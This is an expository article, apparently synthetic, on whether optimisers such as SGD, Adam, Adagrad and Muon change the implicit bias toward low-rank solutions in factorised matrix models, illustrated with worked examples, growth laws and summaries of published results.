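# Does the choice of optimiser change the implicit bias toward low-rank solutions? SGD, momentum, Adam, RMSProp, Adagrad and Muon compared

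## Background: implicit bias, rank and the optimisers compared

Implicit bias, also called implicit regularisation, is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, without an added penalty that favours them. Training adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers inside it) step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how poorly the model fits the data. The optimiser is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change in the parameters. The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, moves the parameters slightly in the steepest downhill direction at each step.

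When a model is a product of matrices and its weights start near zero, gradient descent tends to end at low-rank matrices, roughly those built from few independent patterns. But most people train neural networks with momentum, Adam or, more recently, Muon, and it is far from obvious that these optimisers have the same tendency.

### Many solutions, one training run

Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than training examples. In a linear model, fitting n data points exactly means solving n equations. If the model has more than n parameters, some nonzero vector is orthogonal to every data point, and adding any multiple of it to one exact fit gives another. The predictions on the training data stay the same, but predictions on new data may change a great deal. So if one exact fit exists, infinitely many do, and each is called an interpolating solution.

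Learning theory traditionally treats this as a danger. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) illustrates it with noisy points scattered around a cubic curve, where a polynomial of degree 8 matches the points better than a cubic does and overfits. The textbook remedies are a smaller model or an explicit penalty, for instance on the size of the weights. Neural networks often predict well without either. Their predictions can improve as they grow past the size at which they first fit the training set perfectly, a pattern called double descent. Implicit bias is the usual suspected cause.

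Every interpolating solution minimises the loss, so the loss cannot explain why training ends at one rather than another. That depends on where training starts and how the optimiser moves. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), a set of lectures, compares different algorithms to walkers who take different routes down the same hill and arrive at different beaches, all at sea level. In *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, Varma and Hassibi (2025) ask which bias would give the best predictions, a question that makes sense only because interpolating solutions differ in how well they predict.

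### Rank, and two smooth ways of counting it

Any matrix W splits into a sum of simple pieces,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

This is the singular value decomposition. The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values, or strengths, and the unit vectors u and v are the singular directions. The term σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ takes the part of the input along v₁, multiplies it by σ₁ and outputs it along u₁. A mode is one strength together with its two directions, and the rank of W is the number of modes with nonzero strength.

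Exact rank is a poor measure for trained matrices because training almost never drives a singular value to zero. A matrix with one very large singular value and 99 tiny ones has rank 100. Researchers therefore use smooth measures of rank, two of which matter for comparing optimisers.

The effective rank of a matrix is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy of the pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared singular values) divided by the square of the largest singular value.

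A matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 has rank 4. Each singular value's share of their sum is 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 respectively. The entropy of these shares is 1.213, and its exponential, the effective rank, is 3.36. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, (16 + 4 + 1 + 1)/16 = 1.375. Adding a fifth singular value of 0.001 raises the exact rank to 5, but the effective rank rises only from 3.364 to 3.367 and the stable rank stays at 1.375 to three decimal places.

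Both measures equal r for a matrix with exactly r nonzero singular values, all equal. Otherwise they can differ a lot, because squaring the singular values lets the largest one dominate the stable rank. They can even order two matrices differently. A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 2 and a stable rank of 2, so it has a lower effective rank than the 4, 2, 1, 1 matrix but a higher stable rank. A claim that one optimiser yields lower rank than another therefore needs to specify the measure.

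### Completing and sensing a matrix

Matrix sensing is the task of recovering an unknown matrix W* from linear measurements yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, W*⟩, where each Aᵢ is a known matrix and the brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". Matrix completion is the special case in which each Aᵢ picks out a single entry, so the task is to fill in the missing entries of W* from the known ones. Its standard application is predicting how people would rate films they have not seen.

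A preference for low rank helps recover missing data to the extent that the true matrix has low rank. Suppose the top row of a 2×2 matrix is (1, 2) and the bottom row is (2, ?). Any number in the last place fits the three known entries, but only 4 gives a matrix of rank 1, because then the second row is twice the first. If the true matrix has rank 1, choosing the lowest-rank matrix recovers the missing entry exactly. If the true entry is 0, the same choice gives the wrong answer.

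In larger problems, the same reasoning involves counting degrees of freedom. An n×n matrix of rank r has r(2n − r) of them, far fewer than its n² entries when r is small. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) uses a 40×40 matrix of rank 3, which has 1,600 entries but only 3 × 77 = 231 degrees of freedom, and takes twice as many measurements as there are degrees of freedom. Infinitely many matrices fit these measurements, including many of rank well above 3, but a rank-3 solution has a good chance of being the true matrix. Success is measured by the recovery error, which is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the learned and true matrices, divided by the Frobenius norm of the true matrix. Singh bases the main claims on this error rather than on effective rank because a matrix can have low effective rank and still be far from the target.

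Both tasks are linked to neural networks by the way the model represents W. One can train the entries of W directly (depth 1), write W as a product of two trained matrices, W = W₂W₁ (depth 2, the usual matrix factorisation), or write it as a product of L matrices. A product of matrices is a neural network without its nonlinear parts, which is why theorists use the problem as a test-bed. The factors can be as large as W itself, so the product can have any rank, but factoring changes the route that training takes. At depth 1, gradient descent from zero leaves the missing entry of the 2×2 example at 0, since the loss does not depend on that entry and its gradient is always zero. At depth 2, the missing entry depends on the same factors as the known ones, strong modes grow faster than weak ones, and training from small initial values tends towards a low-rank result.

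### The update rules

Here w denotes the parameters, g the gradient of the loss at the current step, and η the learning rate. The arrow means "replace by". Squares, square roots and divisions act on each entry separately, and the running quantities m and v start at zero.

| Optimiser | One step | Momentum | Rescales each coordinate | Acts on singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | w ← w − ηg | no | no | no |
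| Heavy-ball momentum | m ← βm + g, then w ← w − ηm | yes | no | no |
| Adagrad | v ← v + g², then w ← w − ηg/√v | no | yes | no |
| RMSProp | v ← βv + (1 − β)g², then w ← w − ηg/√v | no | yes | no |
| Adam | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², then w ← w − ηm̂/(√v̂ + ε) | yes | yes | no |
| Muon | M ← βM + G, split M = UΣVᵀ, then W ← W − ηUVᵀ | yes | no | yes |

SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent with the gradient computed on a small random batch of the data instead of all of it.

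Heavy-ball momentum replaces the current gradient with a decaying sum of current and past gradients. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, in *Overview of mini-batch gradient descent*, compare this to a ball that rolls on the loss surface and builds up speed where the slope is gentle but consistent. With a decay factor of β = 0.9, a constant gradient eventually produces steps ten times as long as SGD would take at the same learning rate.

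Adagrad divides each parameter's step by the square root of the sum of its squared past gradients, so a parameter that has rarely had a nonzero gradient keeps a high learning rate. Duchi, Hazan and Singer wanted the learner to "take notice" of rare but informative features in this way (*Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*).

RMSProp replaces Adagrad's running sum of squared gradients with a decaying average. It comes from the same lecture slides by Hinton and his colleagues, which present it as a fix for an older rule that used only the sign of the gradient. Suppose a weight gets a gradient of +0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth. These sum to zero, so the weight should end up about where it started, but the sign rule would move it nine steps one way and one step back. Dividing by a slowly changing average keeps step sizes roughly equal across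 weights while letting the ten gradients cancel.

Adam combines a fading average of gradients with RMSProp's fading average of squares. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, suggest β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The hats in the table mark corrections for both averages starting at zero: m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ) at step t. Kingma and Ba point out that multiplying every gradient by c multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by c, so the step does not change. This holds only for ε = 0. When gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of about η/ε. Implementations of Adagrad and RMSProp also add an ε.

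Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once. It takes the momentum matrix, keeps its singular directions and sets every nonzero singular value to 1 (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026, *To Use or not to Use Muon*). Computing the singular value decomposition at each step would take too much computation, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications, the Newton–Schulz iteration. Developers now widely use Muon alongside Adam for language models. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash as examples, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports using Muon for the query and key weights and AdamW, an Adam variant, for biases and other non-matrix parameters.

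Muon equalises the singular values of the update, while Adam's first step equalises the sizes of its entries. Suppose the gradient matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), so its singular values are 4 and 2. Gradient descent takes a step whose singular values are in the same ratio, 4 to 2. Muon's first step is proportional to the identity matrix, whose singular values are 1 and 1. Adam's first step, with ε = 0, is proportional to g/√g² for each entry, which is the sign of g. The step is therefore proportional to the matrix with 1 in all four places, whose singular values, 2 and 0, are as unequal as possible.

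### One equation, two unknowns

The smallest problem in which the optimiser changes the answer has one data point, the input x = (1, 2) with target 5. The model is linear, so an exact fit means

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5,

and the solutions form a line in the plane. Start at (0, 0) and use the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². Let e = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 be the current error. The gradient is then (e, 2e), or e·(1, 2).

Every gradient is thus a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent can only reach points of the form (c, 2c), and the only one that solves the equation is (1, 2). With η = 0.1 it moves through (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75) towards (1, 2), halving the error at each step. Every solution has the form (1, 2) + t·(2, −1). Those two vectors are perpendicular, so its squared length is 5 + 5t², and (1, 2) is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Characterizing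 Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that, for linear models in general, gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point if it converges, whatever the step sizes and with or without mini-batches. From a zero start, the same holds with heavy-ball momentum.

If we run Adagrad from the same point, the first gradient is (−5, −10), so the accumulated squares are (25, 100) and their square roots are (5, 10). Dividing the gradient by these roots gives (−1, −1). Both parameters therefore move by η, even though the second coordinate's gradient is twice as large.

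This goes on for the whole run. At step t the gradient is eₜ·(1, 2), so any weighted sum of squared gradients has the form S·(1, 4), where S is the same weighted sum of the squared errors. Its root is √S·(1, 2). Any weighted sum of gradients, which is what Adam's momentum is, has the form A·(1, 2). The quotient is

A·(1, 2) / (√S·(1, 2)) = (A/√S)·(1, 1).

The input entries, 1 and 2, appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. Adagrad, RMSProp and Adam with ε = 0 differ in A and S, and so in speed, but all of them keep w₁ = w₂. When both weights equal c, the equation becomes 3c = 5, so a run that converges ends at (5/3, 5/3). With η = 1, for instance, both Adagrad weights go through 1, 1.37 and 1.53. Descent on the sign of the gradient behaves the same way, provided the step size shrinks to zero. Otherwise, as Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) point out in *Can Muon Fine-tune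 Adam-Pretrained Models?*, the iterates jump back and forth across the line of solutions.

The point (5/3, 5/3) is longer than (1, 2), about 2.36 against 2.24, but its largest entry is smaller, 1.67 against 2. Qu and colleagues prove that for a single input, sign descent reaches the solution with the smallest possible largest entry. They also treat Muon in this setting, where it ends at (1, 2), as gradient descent does. This is because the weights form a matrix with a single row, so the update has only one singular value, and setting it to 1 changes only the length of the step. Coordinate descent changes only the parameter with the largest gradient at each step, which here is always w₂, and it stops at (0, 2.5).

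With several data points, the gradient mixes them in proportions that shift during training, and the scales no longer cancel automatically. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, prove that they still cancel under one condition. Let X be the matrix of inputs and y the vector of targets. If the vector sign(Xᵀy) fits the targets up to a constant factor, then Adagrad, RMSProp and Adam all converge to a multiple of that vector when started from zero. Wilson and colleagues found no simple formula for the end point outside such special cases. There is also no general law that every optimiser minimises "its own" norm. Gunasekar and colleagues show that steepest descent under an arbitrary norm need not reach the solution with the smallest such norm, even with infinitesimal steps. When they ran natural gradient descent, which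 rescales the gradient according to the current position, on the same input (1, 2), the end point changed with the step size.

The two solutions give different predictions for new inputs. For x = (1, 0), the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 1.67, and we cannot tell from the single training example which is better. Wilson and colleagues constructed problems in which the choice determines the test error.

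The example can't show differences in rank, because a single nonzero row has rank 1 whatever its entries. Rank can vary only if the model has a full matrix, and gradient descent's tendency toward low rank appears only if that matrix is a product of factors. It is then stranger for an optimiser to depend on the coordinates, because the entries of the factors have no meaning of their own. Hinton and his colleagues had already noted that adaptive learning rates deal only with effects aligned with the axes, while momentum works the same however the axes lie. The question about the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 is harder for matrices. When infinitely many matrices of different rank fit the data, does changing the optimiser change the rank of the one training finds, and does that make the predictions any better or worse?

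## Gradient descent on factorised matrices: how low rank arises

Gradient descent on w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, started from zero, converges to (1, 2). If we instead write each unknown as a square, w₁ = a² and w₂ = b², and run gradient descent on a and b from near zero, it ends close to (0, 2.5), even though every solution with nonnegative entries can still be represented.

The chain rule explains the change. Let e = a² + 2b² − 5 be the error. The gradient of ½e² with respect to a is 2ae, and w₁ changes 2a times as fast as a does, so with very small steps w₁ changes at rate −4e·w₁. The same calculation gives −8e·w₂ for w₂. Each unknown grows in proportion to its own size, and w₂ grows at twice the relative rate of w₁. If both start at s, then by the time w₁ has grown k-fold, w₂ has grown k²-fold, so w₂ = w₁²/s throughout the run. The end point must also satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so it is (1.35, 1.82) for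 s = 1, (0.16, 2.42) for s = 0.01, and (0.002, 2.499) for s = 10⁻⁶.

Placing w₁ = a² and w₂ = b² on the diagonal of a 2×2 matrix W gives the depth-2 factorisation W = UUᵀ, with U = diag(a, b). The singular values of W are w₁ and w₂, so the smaller the initialisation, the closer W comes to rank 1.

### The nuclear-norm conjecture

The point (0, 2.5) also has the smallest sum w₁ + w₂ of any nonnegative solution. For a matrix, the sum of the singular values is called the nuclear norm. Researchers use it as a substitute for rank because it is convex, which lets a solver minimise it exactly. Given enough measurements of a low-rank matrix, and under some technical conditions, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm is that matrix.

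Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, conjectured that gradient descent on a two-factor model finds this solution with no penalty in the loss. They studied symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, written as X = UUᵀ, with U the same size as X so that the factorisation did not limit the rank. The conjecture is about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starting from a full-rank matrix multiplied by a small number α. If the end point approaches a matrix that fits the data as α shrinks to zero, that matrix should have the smallest nuclear norm of all those that fit.

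The evidence came from experiments on 50×50 matrices. With a true matrix of rank 2 and 300 random measurements, gradient descent on U, started at a Frobenius norm of 10⁻⁴, reached almost exactly the minimum nuclear norm and recovered the matrix well. Gradient descent on the entries of X also fitted the measurements but did not recover the true matrix. Theory predicts this for depth 1, because gradient descent started from zero converges to the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, which need not have low rank. Gradient descent on U still found solutions with a small nuclear norm when given only 25 measurements, too few to recover the matrix.

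Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture when the measurement matrices commute (AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair) and the start is a small multiple of the identity. Commuting symmetric matrices share their eigenvectors, so the problem splits into a separate scalar problem for each eigenvalue, as it did for w₁ and w₂. Each eigenvalue of X equals α times an exponential. To reach a fixed size from a tiny α, an eigenvalue needs an exponent of about log(1/α), and as α shrinks, only the eigenvalues tied for the largest exponent stay above zero. These conditions on the eigenvalues and their exponents are exactly the optimality conditions for the least nuclear norm.

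Measurements that pick out single entries mostly do not commute, so the proof does not cover matrix completion, the case of most interest. The evidence for the conjecture there came from simulations, including a sweep of symmetric 3×3 problems with four known entries. Small initialisations gave nearly minimal nuclear norms, but an initialisation of norm 1 often did not. In hindsight, the result on MovieLens, a set of 100,000 film ratings, seems to support the conjecture less well. Gradient descent on two factors reached a nuclear norm of 8,876, 6% above the minimum of 8,391, but its test error was 0.263, compared with 0.288 for the minimum-norm solution.

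### Deeper products and fewer data

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) tested the conjecture with too few known entries for nuclear-norm minimisation to succeed, because rank and nuclear norm are easiest to tell apart there. They generated random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, revealed some of the entries, and trained products of 2, 3 and 4 full-size factors. The learning rate and the standard deviation of the initial weights were both 10⁻³. Each run used the full batch and stopped when the loss fell below 10⁻⁶ or after a million steps.

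With many known entries, every depth recovered the matrix, and so did nuclear-norm minimisation. With few known entries, depths 3 and 4 were indistinguishable and recovered it much better than depth 2. All the factorised models had a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, and both differences were larger for the deeper models. So gradient descent favoured low rank over low nuclear norm.

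This contradicted the obvious extension of the 2017 theory. Arora and colleagues had proved that, for commuting measurements, products of any depth also end at the solution with the least nuclear norm, which would suggest that depth makes no difference. They also ruled out the idea that deeper products minimise a quantity closer to rank, the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values for some p below 1, because in some commuting problems the end point is not even a local minimum of that sum.

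The experiment dates from 2019 and is small. It uses synthetic matrices and plain gradient descent, with error bars over three runs that differ only in their random initialisation. The comparison between depths is also not quite like for like, because deeper products start smaller. Weights of standard deviation 10⁻³ give a 100×100 factor a largest singular value of about 0.02, so the product's largest singular value starts at no more than about 4×10⁻⁴ at depth 2 and 8×10⁻⁶ at depth 3. Some of the advantage of depth could therefore come from the smaller start. Reducing the initial standard deviation to a half and then a quarter of its original value improved the depth-2 results and left the deeper models unchanged. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that depth 2 might eventually catch up, but only with initialisations far smaller than people normally use.

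### The growth law

Following a single mode shows why depth matters. Suppose the L factors are balanced, so that each has the same strength a along the mode and the mode's total strength is σ = aᴸ. Let g = −⟨∇ℓ(W), uvᵀ⟩ be the rate at which the loss ℓ falls as the mode's strength increases, where u and v are the mode's directions.

1. Raising one factor's share by a small δ raises σ by aᴸ⁻¹δ, because the other L − 1 factors multiply it. Gradient descent therefore moves each share at speed aᴸ⁻¹g.
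2. All L factors move at once, and each passes its movement on to σ multiplied by aᴸ⁻¹ again. The total speed is L·aᴸ⁻¹·aᴸ⁻¹g = L·a²ᴸ⁻²g.
3. Since a = σ^(1/L), this equals

dσ/dt = L·σ^(2−2/L)·g.

A weak mode grows slowly because the gradient reaching each factor is small and because a change in each factor has little effect on the product. Arora and colleagues proved the law for whole matrices and any analytic loss, assuming infinitely small steps and factors that start balanced, as random weights near zero approximately are. The singular directions also change, and they can stop changing only when they align with those of the gradient.

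The table shows how fast a mode of strength 0.01 and a mode of strength 0.1 grow under an equal push, g = 1.

| Depth L | Growth law | Speed at σ = 0.01 | Speed at σ = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2σg | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 3 | 3σ^(4/3)g | 0.0065 | 0.139 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 4σ^(3/2)g | 0.004 | 0.126 | 31.6 |

At depth 1, a mode's strength has no effect on its growth. Each additional factor increases the advantage of strong modes, though by less and less, and the ratio cannot exceed 100.

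In practice the pushes differ too. Arora and colleagues solved the case of a single measurement, in which the pushes on two modes keep a constant ratio once the directions have settled. If both modes start at 0.001 and one gets half the push of the other, then by the time the stronger reaches 1, the weaker has reached 0.50 at depth 1, 0.032 at depth 2, 0.0060 at depth 3 and 0.0038 at depth 4. From depth 3 on, the weaker mode stays below a fixed limit however large the stronger one grows, and in this example the limit at depth 3 is 0.008.

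### One mode after another

The simplest case to solve completely is the one where every entry of the target is known. A mode with target strength μ then feels the push μ − σ, and at depth 2 the law becomes dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ). Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, give the solution for a start at s:

σ(t) = sμ / (s + (μ − s)·e^(−2μt)).

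This curve stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply at roughly time log(1/s)/(2μ). With targets of 10, 5 and 1 and a starting value of 10⁻⁴, the three modes reach half their final strength at times 0.58, 1.08 and 4.61, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. When the first mode is halfway up, at 5, the second is at 0.03 and the third at 0.0003. The matrix is therefore close to rank 1 at first, then to rank 2, then to rank 3.

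Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, ran gradient descent with finite steps on a 200×200 matrix with these three eigenvalues. They used another smooth measure of rank, the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value. It dropped to about 1 early in training and then rose through a series of plateaus, which fell inside the time windows their theorem predicted. For these eigenvalues the plateaus are at 1, 15/10 = 1.5 and 16/10 = 1.6.

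When every entry is known, only one matrix fits exactly, so sequential learning affects only the path to it, and training gives a low-rank matrix only if it stops early. When entries are missing, sequential learning also affects the end point. If two modes are enough to fit all the known entries, the error reaches zero once the second is learned. The gradient on the other modes then vanishes before they have had time to grow, so they stay near their tiny initial values and the matrix ends up close to rank two.

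Li and colleagues turned this idea into an explicit procedure, greedy low-rank learning, for symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues. It starts at the zero matrix and finds the direction in which the loss falls fastest, which is the top eigenvector of the negative gradient. It adds a tiny rank-1 matrix in that direction and trains with the rank capped at 1 until the loss stops falling. If the result still does not fit the data, it adds another tiny rank-1 matrix along the top eigenvector of the new negative gradient, raises the cap to 2, and trains the whole matrix again. It repeats this step, raising the cap by 1 each time, until the matrix fits the data.

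Gradient flow has no rank cap, but from a vanishingly small start it follows nearly the same path. Near zero the loss is almost linear in W, so each step multiplies U by almost the same matrix. Repeated multiplication by a fixed matrix is the power method, the standard way to find a top eigenvector, because the component along that eigenvector outgrows all the others. When the rank-1 fit stalls, the remaining modes are still tiny and the loss is again almost linear in their contribution to W, so the component along the next eigenvector grows to dominate them in the same way.

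Li and colleagues proved this most fully for the first phase at depth 2, where they needed little more than a unique largest eigenvalue. For the later phases, they assumed regularity conditions that they expect almost every problem to meet but did not verify. At depth 3 or more, their main theorem covers only the first phase, starting from a multiple of the identity. They supported the rest with experiments on a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries known. Over 20 random initialisations at each scale, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely as the scale shrank.

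The theorem refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture. In one counterexample, the known entries of a symmetric 4×4 matrix are (1,3) = 1, (1,4) = 100 and (2,3) = 100, along with their mirror images. The rank-1 solution vvᵀ, with v = (1, 100, 1, 100), has a nuclear norm of 20,002, about 50 times the minimum of 400, which a rank-2 solution attains. In the limit of vanishingly small initialisation, gradient flow converges to the rank-1 solution.

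### When every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, used a 2×2 matrix to rule out every other norm as the explanation. The known entries are 1 in both off-diagonal places and 0 at the bottom right, and the top-left entry x is missing. The nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms are all smallest at x = 0, and minimising any other norm also keeps x within a bounded interval. The effective rank, however, falls as x grows, because the singular values of an exact solution always multiply to 1, so one goes to infinity and the other to zero. The effective rank is 2 at x = 0 and 1.06 at x = 10.

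Under the growth law, a singular value slows as it approaches zero and never crosses it, so at depth 2 or more the determinant of W keeps its initial sign. Half of all random starts have a positive determinant. In those runs, x·w₂₂ always stays larger than w₁₂·w₂₁. As the model fits the data, w₁₂·w₂₁ approaches 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0, so x must grow to infinity. When the loss reaches 10⁻⁶, x is above 700. Every norm of W diverges, and its effective rank falls towards 1.

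In Razin and Cohen's experiments, the missing entry grew as the loss fell, especially at depth 3 and above. Their theorem does not cover initialisations with a negative determinant, and the divergence depends on one known entry being exactly 0. If that entry is small but nonzero, the norms stay finite but can still end up far above their minimum.

The completion problem from the background section, with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?), is of this milder kind. Filling in 1 gives the smallest nuclear norm, with singular values 3 and 1. Filling in 4 gives the rank-1 matrix, with singular values 5 and 0. If the initial matrix has a positive determinant, the final entry cannot be below 4, because the determinant of the completed matrix is the missing entry minus 4. In the limit as the initialisation shrinks to zero, depth-2 gradient flow fills in exactly 4, as greedy low-rank learning does.

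These results support a tendency towards low rank that no single norm captures, but they do not establish that gradient descent minimises rank in general. More recently, Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025), in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, compared the diverging runs to the power method without its usual rescaling, where the vector's length grows without bound while its direction settles. On that reading, low rank is a property of the directions, and the growth in size is a side effect.

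To separate the two, they kept the size of U bounded and put a nonnegative diagonal matrix D in the middle, X = UDUᵀ, so that the model could still represent every matrix it could before. They tried both versions on a 100×100 matrix of rank 3 with 900 sampled entries. After a million steps, the ordinary factorisation had three large singular values and a tail of small ones, while the bounded version had exactly rank 3. The difference mattered more on real microscope data, where the task was to reconstruct an image of a blood cell that corresponds to a rank-1 matrix. With 20 columns in U, the ordinary factorisation produced a slowly decaying spectrum and a badly corrupted image, while the bounded version converged to rank 1 and produced a clean image. Plain gradient descent is therefore biased towards approximately low rank, and on a hard problem the approximation can be poor after a practical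 number of steps.

### Small starts, enough depth, small steps

Initialisation scale has the largest effect at depth 2. Suppose two modes both start at size s, and the gradient drives the weaker one at a fraction r of the strength of the other. At depth 2, the weaker mode has grown to s^(1−r) by the time the stronger reaches 1. For r = 0.9 and s = 0.001 that is 0.50, so the solution is hardly low-rank. Holding the weaker mode to 0.01 would require s = 10⁻²⁰ at depth 2, but only about 2×10⁻⁵ at depth 3. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) showed more generally that sequential learning needs an exponentially small initialisation at depth 2 and only a polynomially small one in deeper products. This fits the finding of Arora and colleagues that shrinking the initial weights helped at depth 2 and had no effect at depths 3 and 4.

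Modes take longer to start rising in deeper factorisations. A mode with target 1 that starts at 10⁻⁶ begins to rise after about 7 units of time at depth 2 and about 100 at depth 3. Li and colleagues also found little benefit in going beyond depth 3. Their bound on the leftover modes does not improve with more factors, and their experiments were consistent with this.

The sign of the initialisation can matter as well as its size. Chou and colleagues showed that if every factor starts as the same small multiple of the identity, gradient descent learns only the positive eigenvalues of a symmetric target and replaces the negative ones with zeros, because no eigenvalue can cross zero. If one factor starts slightly smaller than the rest, gradient descent can learn the negative eigenvalues too.

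The evidence on step size is more mixed. Steps must be small enough for training to converge, and deeper products need smaller ones. For a fully known matrix whose largest eigenvalue is 10, the condition given by Chou and colleagues is a learning rate below 0.025 at depth 2, 0.0066 at depth 3 and 0.0032 at depth 4. Below that limit, step size seems to have little effect on rank. Arora and colleagues saw no noticeable change when they reduced the learning rate. Hou and colleagues found no clear relation between step size and how fast the singular values decay, though they did find faster decay with smaller initialisations.

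Gunasekar and colleagues had argued that step size should matter, and their argument applies to other optimisers too. For w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, neither step size nor momentum changed the end point, because all the gradients lie in one flat set. The same holds for any matrix trained at depth 1. In the commuting case at depth 2, the reachable matrices form a curved surface. A finite step leaves that surface, and so does momentum, because it carries along gradients from points where the surface had a different slope. Gunasekar and colleagues ran no experiment with momentum.

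## One growth equation under different optimisers

Two things hold a weak mode back under gradient descent: a change in one factor barely moves the product, and the gradient that reaches each factor is small. The first comes from the factorisation itself, so it applies to every optimiser. The second need not matter under Adam, RMSProp, Adagrad and Muon, because they rescale gradients before taking a step. In *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026) put both effects into a single equation, so they can swap optimisers and see what happens to each mode.

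### The equation and its assumptions

Sabanayagam and Lucey train a product of L matrices to equal a target matrix M, with every entry of M known. The loss is half the squared Frobenius distance between the product and M. They assume the factors are balanced and aligned, meaning that each factor has the same positive strength a along a given mode, its singular directions match those of its neighbours, and the outermost directions match those of M. They also assume that the optimiser preserves this arrangement during training. Training uses full-batch gradients, infinitely small steps and no weight decay.

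Under these assumptions the modes do not interact. Each has a strength σ = aᴸ and a target strength μ, and its growth follows in three steps.

1. As in the derivation for gradient descent, the gradient with respect to the mode's strength in one factor is h = (σ − μ)·aᴸ⁻¹ = (σ − μ)·σ^(1−1/L).
2. The optimiser turns h into an update z, so a changes at rate −z.
3. By the chain rule, σ changes L·aᴸ⁻¹ times as fast as a, which gives

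dσ/dt = −L·σ^(1−1/L)·z.

The factor L·σ^(1−1/L) is the same for every optimiser. Only z differs.

| Optimiser | Update z | Growth law for σ | At depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | h | L·σ^(2−2/L)·(μ − σ) | 2σ(μ − σ) |
| Sign descent | the sign of h | L·σ^(1−1/L), towards μ | 2√σ, towards μ |
| Adam without averaging | h / (size of h + ε) | L·σ^(2−2/L)·(μ − σ) / (size of h + ε) | 2σ(μ − σ) / (size of h + ε) |
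| Shampoo | h / d | L·σ^(2−2/L)·(μ − σ) / d | 2σ(μ − σ) / d |

The gradient descent row is the law from *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, with μ − σ as the push. The Adam row sets β₁ = β₂ = 0, so it uses the current gradient and its square in place of Adam's fading averages. RMSProp with β = 0 has the same formula. Sabanayagam and Lucey use this simplification to isolate the effect of the rescaling and do not present it as a theorem about Adam as people run it. The Shampoo optimiser divides by a quantity d built up from all past gradients. Muon has no separate row because it follows the sign-descent law in this aligned setting.

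### How a small mode emerges

Sabanayagam and Lucey describe three phases of mode dynamics. In birth, a small mode with a positive target grows. In settling, which they call saturation, it approaches that target. In decay, a mode whose target is zero (μ = 0) shrinks.

For birth, the laws give the time a mode takes to grow from s to some level b below its target. With gradient descent at depth 2 it is

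ln[b(μ − s) / (s(μ − b))] / (2μ),

and with sign descent, at any depth, it is

b^(1/L) − s^(1/L).

Under sign descent, each factor's strength rises at speed 1 whatever the size of the gradient, so at depth 2 the mode is (√s + t)² until it reaches its target.

The next table applies these laws to two modes that start at s = 10⁻⁶ and lists the time each takes to reach half its target. Time is again steps multiplied by learning rate. The two optimisers need different learning rates, so the useful comparison is between modes in the same row.

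| Optimiser | Depth 2, μ = 1 | Depth 2, μ = 0.1 | Depth 3, μ = 1 | Depth 3, μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 6.9 | 57.6 | 99 | 982 |
| Sign descent | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.36 |

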